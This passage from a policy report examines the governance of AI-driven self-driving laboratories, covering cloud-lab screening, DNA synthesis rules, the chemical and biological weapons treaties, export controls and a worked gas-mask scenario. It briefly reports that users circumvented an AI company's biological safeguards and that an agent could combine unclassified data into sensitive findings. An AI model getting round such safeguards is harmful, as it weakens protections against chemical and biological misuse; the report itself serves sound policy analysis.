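Surrogate models make this problem harder. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 alloys, publishes 90 results and withholds the best 10. If those 10 have similar compositions, a reader can fit a model to the published results and see that performance rises towards the missing compositions. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to withhold a wider range of results, which would make the publication less useful to other scientists. Officials should also review the laboratory's own fitted model before its release,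 since it can predict results that are not in the published data.

The Genesis Mission's shared platform adds to the risk, because an AI agent that is good at finding connections between data sets could also combine unclassified facts into a sensitive one without being asked. Controlling access to each data set separately is then not enough to protect sensitive information, and the platform would also need rules about which combinations a user or agent may search.

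A laboratory that cannot send its secret measurements to an ordinary commercial model can run one on an isolated government network, but it may have to use an older version and do its own maintenance. A model trained on secret data may reproduce a secret for a user who has a clearance but no need to know it. It is safer to keep the data in a separate store that checks each user's permissions and gives the model only what that user may see.

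The restrictions that companies place on biology questions in their public AI models can also obstruct protective work. They may block questions from a team developing a treatment for a biological attack, and the team would need an arrangement with the supplier to get access.

Defence bodies have used commercial laboratories for years. Brockmann and colleagues cite a $9.5 million DARPA award in 2018 to Ginkgo and Transcriptic (later Strateos). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that Transcriptic's robots worked in transparent enclosures about the size of a parking space, each with around 20 devices. A defence customer could reserve a whole enclosure, but it would probably still share the provider's scheduling software, storage and staff with other customers. Even the names of the materials it orders could reveal something about its work. The simplest precaution is to send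 out only general work, such as developing a method on a harmless substitute, and keep sensitive compositions in-house.

**Foreign-made equipment.** A self-driving laboratory contains robot arms, cameras and instruments from many manufacturers. Each device may have its own software and a connection that the maker uses for updates and repairs. A hostile government could try to use that connection to copy data or alter the device, or it could stop the supply of spare parts. Laboratories can block outgoing connections, test updates on a spare machine first and supervise every service visit.

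Replacing all foreign equipment would be expensive and could disrupt the research, because a new instrument may give slightly different readings and the laboratory would have to recalibrate it against the old one. The country of manufacture is only a rough guide to the risk. A domestic instrument with a poorly secured remote-repair service may be easier to break into than a foreign one with no network connection.

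### Safeguards and who pays for them

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for screening and monitoring at cloud laboratories, DNA suppliers and other places where a digital design could become biological material. It argues that no single measure can close all the gaps. The main proposals are customer checks, experiment screening, managed access to sensitive tools and data, and shared incident reports.

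Screening DNA orders is the closest precedent. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify both the customer and the sequence. This helps protect a self-driving laboratory because the check happens before the material arrives and does not depend on the planner, but it does not cover chemistry or explosives.

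*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the reactions of several American biosecurity experts to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST, which must do much of the work within the 340-day introduction period, would receive enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected much more work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

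The US DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded customers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to include them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA had already signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers abroad, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

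The cost of screening appears modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the security benefit of DNA screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, and notes that free software has made compliance cheaper. Any such figure depends heavily on assumptions about how likely and how damaging a rare attack would be. It also applies to DNA, which software can compare with a list of known dangerous sequences, whereas a cloud laboratory has to judge a whole experiment.

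That judgement is harder because each step may look ordinary on its own. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype that converts an experiment into a map of connected steps and applies safety and security rules to the whole. The prototype is a proof of concept from a hackathon, so it offers a sensible design but little evidence that such screening works.

A closed loop makes experiment screening even harder, because the experiments do not exist when the customer places the order. The provider would have to examine the permitted range and, above all, the planner's goal, meaning the quantity it is trying to raise or lower, and check again if the customer changed either. Many companies regard that goal as a trade secret. A defence customer may be legally unable to explain it. A government office that knows the purpose could then vouch for the customer.

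The strongest objection to screening is that nearly all the customers it stops will be honest. Suppose a provider receives 20,000 orders a year, one of them harmful, and its software flags 95% of harmful orders and 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 200 honest orders a year. At 45 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 150 hours of skilled work, and the customers have to wait for an answer. After so many false alarms, the reviewer may also stop paying attention and approve the harmful order.

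Managed access, which limits the most sensitive tools and data to approved users, raises a similar objection. Axios reports that a RAND study from August 2026 includes access controls among nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes tiers in which most biological data would stay open and legitimate scientists could apply for the data most easily misused. Applying would delay researchers without a well-known institution most, because they find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate.

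Restrictions can also tempt honest people to get round them. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that some users had circumvented its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. A provider that treats every breach as an attack will accuse many honest scientists, but if it ignores breaches by scientists, it could miss a customer who does intend harm.

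Shared incident reports would help providers recognise a customer whom others had already refused. Participants at a 2025 workshop in Paris favoured methods of sharing that protect privacy, according to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025). Companies may hesitate to share reports because these can expose a client's plans or the company's own weaknesses. One mistaken report could also lead every laboratory to refuse an innocent customer, so a fair system would need an appeals process and an expiry date for reports.

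Publishing too much about screening would be a mistake as well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets targets for DNA suppliers for 2030, which include preventing attackers from working out which suppliers might let a dangerous order through and ensuring that legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily. Cloud laboratories could pursue the same two aims by verifying an institution once instead of at every order, approving routine work automatically and promising a human decision within a day or two when the software flags something. They could tell customers how long a review takes and how to challenge it, but not exactly what triggers one.

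## Which laws and treaties apply, and what do they miss?

Screening by providers is mostly voluntary, but two treaties forbid nearly every government to develop chemical or biological weapons by any method. Export controls impose further requirements when goods, data or services cross a border, and the United States also attaches conditions to its research funding. The treaties and most export controls were written when people chose every experiment, so they fit self-driving laboratories imperfectly.

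### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Under Article I, they promise never to develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Article II defines every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A laboratory can therefore lawfully hold a gram of nerve agent to test gas masks, but the same gram would be a chemical weapon if its owner planned to attack people with it.

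The definition also covers new chemicals, whether a chemist or software proposed them. Toxic chemicals are all those that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their effect on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". A design in a computer file is not yet a toxic chemical, but the treaty bans development as well as production. A government that designed a new agent in order to use it would therefore probably already be in breach.

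Besides the general ban, the treaty has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states have to limit or declare. Schedule 1 contains known warfare agents and some of their closest precursors, and has the strictest rules:

- A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- It may make them for protective purposes at no more than two facilities. It has to declare both, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check them.
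- A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without any declaration to the OPCW, but this exemption does not cover protective work.

The other two schedules list chemicals with more industrial uses. States have to declare these only above certain yearly amounts, from 1 kilogram for one Schedule 2 chemical to 30 tonnes for those in Schedule 3. A self-driving laboratory that ran 17,500 experiments a year and made 1 gram of a Schedule 3 chemical in each would make 17.5 kilograms, less than a thousandth of the 30-tonne threshold. That threshold suits factories, which can make enough for military use, but a laboratory can learn a great deal from milligrams.

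New substances are not on the schedules until states add them. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, states took until June 2020 to add that family of agents to Schedule 1. Using such an agent as a weapon was illegal throughout, but the strictest limits and declaration requirements did not apply to it during those 27 months.

The timetable for declarations also suits self-driving laboratories poorly. A state has to describe the next year's planned work at its Schedule 1 facilities at least 90 days before the year begins. It can add new work at a declared Schedule 2 site later, with at least five days' notice. A planner that chooses each chemical as the experiments proceed cannot give either period of notice. The practical solution is to declare the full range of chemicals and quantities the planner may use, much as a nuclear operator seeks approval for a range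 of experiments. This would be less informative than a list of definite plans, so inspectors would also need to see the logs afterwards.

Intent is even harder to establish. Inspectors can often infer it from amounts, because testing masks does not require 100 tonnes of nerve agent. But a self-driving laboratory might hold 1,000 toxic compounds at 10 milligrams each, or 10 grams in all, which could be used either to test a filter thoroughly or to search for compounds that filters miss. The treaty does not require anyone to declare the goal given to the planning software, although that would be better evidence because it shows whether the experiments were meant to reduce or increase what gets through the filter.

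### What the OPCW's advisers recommend

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has followed AI for more than a decade and covered it in reports to the treaty's review conferences in 2018 and 2023. At one session, the board heard seven outside briefings, including one on laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024). In October 2024, 190 people from 46 member states met in Rabat to discuss AI and the treaty. According to OPCW (2025), the conference discussed the risks of AI and highlighted the need to make its benefits available to all regions.

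A working group of 15 experts then spent 2025 studying the subject, and its conclusions appeared in March 2026 in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group found that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but that commercial equipment and better software are making them easier to use. Governments have traditionally looked for weapons programmes by watching purchases of chemicals and equipment. If a customer designs a molecule on a computer and a distant laboratory makes it, those purchases may reveal only part of the activity. Login checks, job requests and activity logs then become more important as evidence.

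One of the group's 16 recommendations is that the OPCW formally monitor automated laboratories, build its own expertise, meet leading developers and run exercises based on real uses. Another is that the OPCW keep a list of companies whose software plans chemical syntheses, with special attention to those that do not verify their users. The group also wants a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries.

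These steps would help the OPCW understand the technology, but none of the 16 would require a state to declare an automated laboratory or the goal set for a planner. The experts acknowledge that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but think it could contribute to certification standards. Their report is advisory, and only member states can change what the treaty requires them to declare.

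### Biological weapons: the same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective, medical or other peaceful justification. The ban applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers organisms designed by software. Article I also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them.

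Unlike the chemical treaty, whose rules a planner can outpace, the biological treaty has no schedules, declaration thresholds or inspection body. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The treaty leaves nearly all the checking to national governments, so a self-driving laboratory that works on pathogens faces no international inspections, however quickly it works.

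It also lacks a counterpart to the OPCW's advisory board. In February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to try out a scientific advisory body for the treaty, with AI as the trial topic. IAP, the international network of science academies that hosted the meeting, reports that participants called for continuous review of AI trends. Governments negotiated over a permanent body in December 2024 but did not agree on one.

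### Export controls and remote laboratories

Export controls are national laws that require a licence before certain items leave a country. The 43 members of the Australia Group agree on common control lists for chemistry and biology, and each applies them through its own law. In the EU, that law is the 2021 dual-use regulation. Its catch-all rules can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that the item may be for a weapons programme.

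Brockmann and colleagues follow a customer through each step of using a foreign cloud laboratory and ask which controls could apply. Physical samples are the simplest part, and the rest is much less certain:

| What crosses the border | When it may need a licence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and products | They are listed, or a catch-all rule applies | Whether the provider can recognise a hidden purpose |
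| Instructions and results | They contain information required to develop, produce or use a listed item | When early results stop being exempt as basic scientific research |
| Access to the provider's software | The software is listed | Whether using it over the internet counts as an export |
| Robot time and advice | They count as technical assistance | Whether an automated service fits the definition |

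The software row is uncertain because the customer uses the program through a web page and never receives a copy, which stays on the provider's servers. Only some governments treat this as an export, so the same session could need a licence in one country but not in another.

Technical assistance usually means instruction, training, consulting or other support from people, so a robot that carries out a customer's commands does not fit the usual wording well. The case for requiring a licence is stronger if the provider's staff help design the experiment. A provider that replaced its advisers with a language-model agent might therefore face fewer clear duties, even though the customer would get similar help.

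The legal status of a self-driving laboratory's data can also change during a campaign. The first results may be basic research, and the last may be a working recipe for a controlled product. If a customer abroad sees measurements in near-real time, the information may leave the country before anyone has classified it. The safest approach is to classify the most sensitive result the campaign could produce, and obtain any necessary licence, before the campaign starts.

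When no goods move, customs officers have nothing to inspect. Investigators could later use the laboratory's records, which show every command and measurement. But Brockmann and colleagues point out that in many countries a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. A log can show that the software ordered an experiment, but not that the provider knew what the customer wanted it for. Evidence that staff had helped a customer avoid extra screening would be much stronger.

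Export controls also rarely apply to a customer in the same country as the laboratory. Domestic laws on chemicals, pathogens and weapons do apply, but they may not require the provider to ask what an experiment is for.

### American rules on biology, compared with Britain's

The main U.S. rule on risky biological research is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). It bans federal funding for research that seeks to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could result. The seven ways include making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that merely could have such an outcome needs an independent review before it can receive federal money.

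The policy allows purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country on a list of concern. The full policy applies once a proposal includes making or modifying the agent. A self-driving laboratory combines design and production in one cycle, so a team that is free to let software design an organism may still need approval before the machines make it.

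The lead scientist must keep checking whether the work has moved into the banned category and, if it may have, stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy makes no exception for experiments chosen by software, so a self-driving laboratory would need a way to detect such a result and stop the loop before the next round. A planner that ran 200 experiments a day could otherwise do a lot of banned work before a weekly review.

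National security work still needs a review, but it can get one within 30 days instead of the usual 90. The policy expressly allows the development of vaccines and other countermeasures. It does not bind institutions that receive no federal money, but it encourages them to follow similar procedures and says that not doing so may affect their eligibility for grants and contracts.

The policy is not yet fully in effect. On 28 July, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, announced in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was working to implement the policy. Universities and other institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review panels. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work remains in place until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

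American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how voluntary guidance from 2010, revised in 2023, became a condition of federal funding, and how an executive order in mid-2025 left that condition's future uncertain. The policy of 5 November 2026 replaced that system. According to NTI, suppliers who want federally funded customers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), use screening software that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years.

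The policy's rules for benchtop machines, which make DNA on site, suit a self-driving laboratory best. A machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The check is automatic for each order, so it can keep pace with a planner that works overnight. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the requirement applies only to new machines, Wang reports. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins for older machines but does not require them to.

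Congress could extend screening to private customers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Department of Commerce to write binding rules, and the House has a related bill. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass before then.

In Great Britain, some of the main legal duties depend on what a laboratory does rather than who funds it. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone who plans to modify a microorganism in a laboratory must first assess the risk. Work in the two highest of the four risk classes cannot start without official consent. A privately funded cloud laboratory has the same duties as a university. But the regulations aim to prevent accidental harm, so they are less useful against a customer who hides a weapons purpose. Some American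 rules also apply regardless of who pays, but the best known, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers only listed pathogens and toxins.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US policy on high-risk biology | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Issued; still being put into effect |
| US policy on DNA screening | The same recipients, and suppliers who sell to them | Phasing in; full force in October 2027 |
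| US Senate and House bills | Suppliers across the US market | Not law |
| British regulations on modified organisms | Anyone who does the work | In force since 2014 |
| British guidance on DNA screening | Nobody; it was voluntary when published | Published October 2024 |

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. That could work for DNA, where a few large markets matter to most suppliers, but no similar purchasing rule covers the chemicals or robot time that a self-driving laboratory buys.

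### A filter, a ministry and a laboratory abroad

Suppose the defence ministry of country A pays a commercial cloud laboratory in country B to improve the filter in a gas mask. A company in country C runs the planning software as an online service. For each run, the software chooses the filter's ingredients and a test vapour from lists that people have approved, and it tries to reduce how much vapour gets through. All three countries have joined both treaties and have export controls like the EU's.

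Both treaties permit the project because its purpose is protection. Many more of the Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules apply if the test vapour is a Schedule 1 nerve agent than if it is a harmless substitute. The laboratory could not make any of the nerve agent for this work unless B had declared the site as one of its two facilities for protective production. If A shipped the agent instead, both governments would have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand, so the software could not add a second imported agent overnight. B also could not pass the agent on to a third country.

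The ministry would therefore do better to search for filters in the cloud laboratory using harmless substitutes, and then test the best few against real agents at its own declared facility.

| | Main duties | What the treaties and export controls leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry in A | Keep the work protective; obtain licences for controlled samples and data it sends abroad | Whether it must explain the planner's goal to anyone outside A |
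| Provider in B | Obey B's chemical laws; obtain licences for controlled results and products it sends back | How thoroughly it must check the ministry's stated purpose |
| Software supplier in C | Obtain a licence if C treats access to controlled software as an export | Whether it must know what its software is optimising |
| Government of A | Ensure that the ministry obeys both treaties; report on its chemical protection programme to the OPCW each year | Whether that report must mention software that selects experiments |
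| Government of B | Ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve permitted purposes; license exports | Whether it must inspect a laboratory that uses only unlisted substitutes |
| Government of C | License exports; prosecute companies that knowingly help a weapons programme | Whether it must find out how foreign customers use the software |

The ministry needs advice on export controls even if it sends no chemicals. The EU's control list includes filter canisters designed to protect against chemical warfare agents, and the technology for developing them. The project's results may therefore need an export licence, and the provider may become the exporter when it returns them.

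If the planner runs on servers in a third country, C, each measurement goes from B to C before the next experiment starts. A licence for transfers between A and B would not automatically cover those transfers. The ministry may not know where the servers are unless its contract requires the supplier to disclose their location.

The hardest case is a campaign that finds a vapour that passes easily through every filter. Mask designers need to know this, but it would also help an attacker. In federally funded American biology, researchers would have to stop and report an unexpected result that might fall in the banned category. The chemical treaty and export controls impose no such general duty for an unlisted chemical. The software would record the result and choose another filter, and hundreds of further runs could reveal the weakness in detail.

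A good contract could settle much of this before the first run. It could fix the planner's goal, the approved vapours and the location of the servers, and name the person who classifies the results. It could specify which results pause the campaign until a person reviews them. Each party would then know its duties, but no government would be required to supervise the whole project. An official in B might see a harmless vapour, an official in C might see ordinary optimisation software, and an official in A might see a purchase of laboratory services.

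### How secret protective work looks from outside

To foreign intelligence officers, a defence ministry's defensive research might look much like a search for a chemical that defeats masks. In both cases, they could see the ministry buy robots, store hundreds of toxic compounds and publish nothing. A slow programme gives other governments time to ask questions before it produces much. If a self-driving laboratory can do years of testing in months, a nervous rival may start its own programme instead of waiting for an answer. Each government could then regard its own work as defensive and the other's as a threat, a pattern that political scientists call a security dilemma.

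This suspicion has also arisen in a case that did not involve self-driving laboratories. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that an American defence agency had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The plant made only harmless microbes, and officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that the government had left the plant out of the annual reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange, and that Americans would have been alarmed to find such a plant in another country.

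Annual reports are one way states try to reassure each other about their defence programmes. In 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that they should describe their national biological defence programmes, including aims, funding and facilities. But only a little over half of the members have sent reports in recent years, and some of the reports are not public. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to report on their protective programmes to the OPCW each year. Neither reporting system includes a specific question about closed loops.

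Governments could also voluntarily report the number and location of self-driving laboratories that handle toxic chemicals or pathogens, the approximate number of experiments a year, and the largest quantity of these materials each laboratory may hold. They could publish the goals they forbid, such as making a substance more toxic or better at passing through a filter, and name the office that approves exceptions. None of this would reveal which filter worked best, but a rival could still learn something about the size of the programme, so governments may prefer to exchange the figures privately or give ranges.

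The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) offers no such reassurance. It requires outside partners to follow classification and export-control rules and directs officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, but it mentions neither weapons treaty, although both bind the United States. Explaining publicly how the mission keeps its chemistry and biology within the treaties would take little effort and reveal no results.

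Visits provide stronger evidence than written statements. In 2016 Germany invited foreign experts to examine its armed forces' Institute of Microbiology in Munich as a voluntary exercise under the Biological Weapons Convention. Visitors to a self-driving laboratory could check the stores, the waste, the interlocks and the list of approved materials. They could also ask staff to enter a forbidden goal and see whether the system blocked it.

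The rules for formal inspections are less helpful here. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can demand a challenge inspection of another, though none is known to have done so. The inspected state may protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors could still learn a lot from the benches and bottles in an ordinary laboratory, but much of the evidence of intent in a self-driving laboratory is in the computers. The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance which records inspectors could see. The planner's goal, the approved limits and the total quantities used would be a reasonable minimum.

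A laboratory could also show, without revealing its records, that it had not rewritten them. Each day, software would calculate a cryptographic fingerprint for each part of the provenance record, a short code that changes if anyone alters that part. The laboratory would give only these codes to the OPCW or another trusted body. If a dispute arose years later, inspectors with permission to see one part of the record could check it against that day's code without seeing the rest. The method would expose later tampering, but it could not show that the original entries were true or that the laboratory had recorded every experiment, so inspectors would still have to compare the record with the chemicals in the store.
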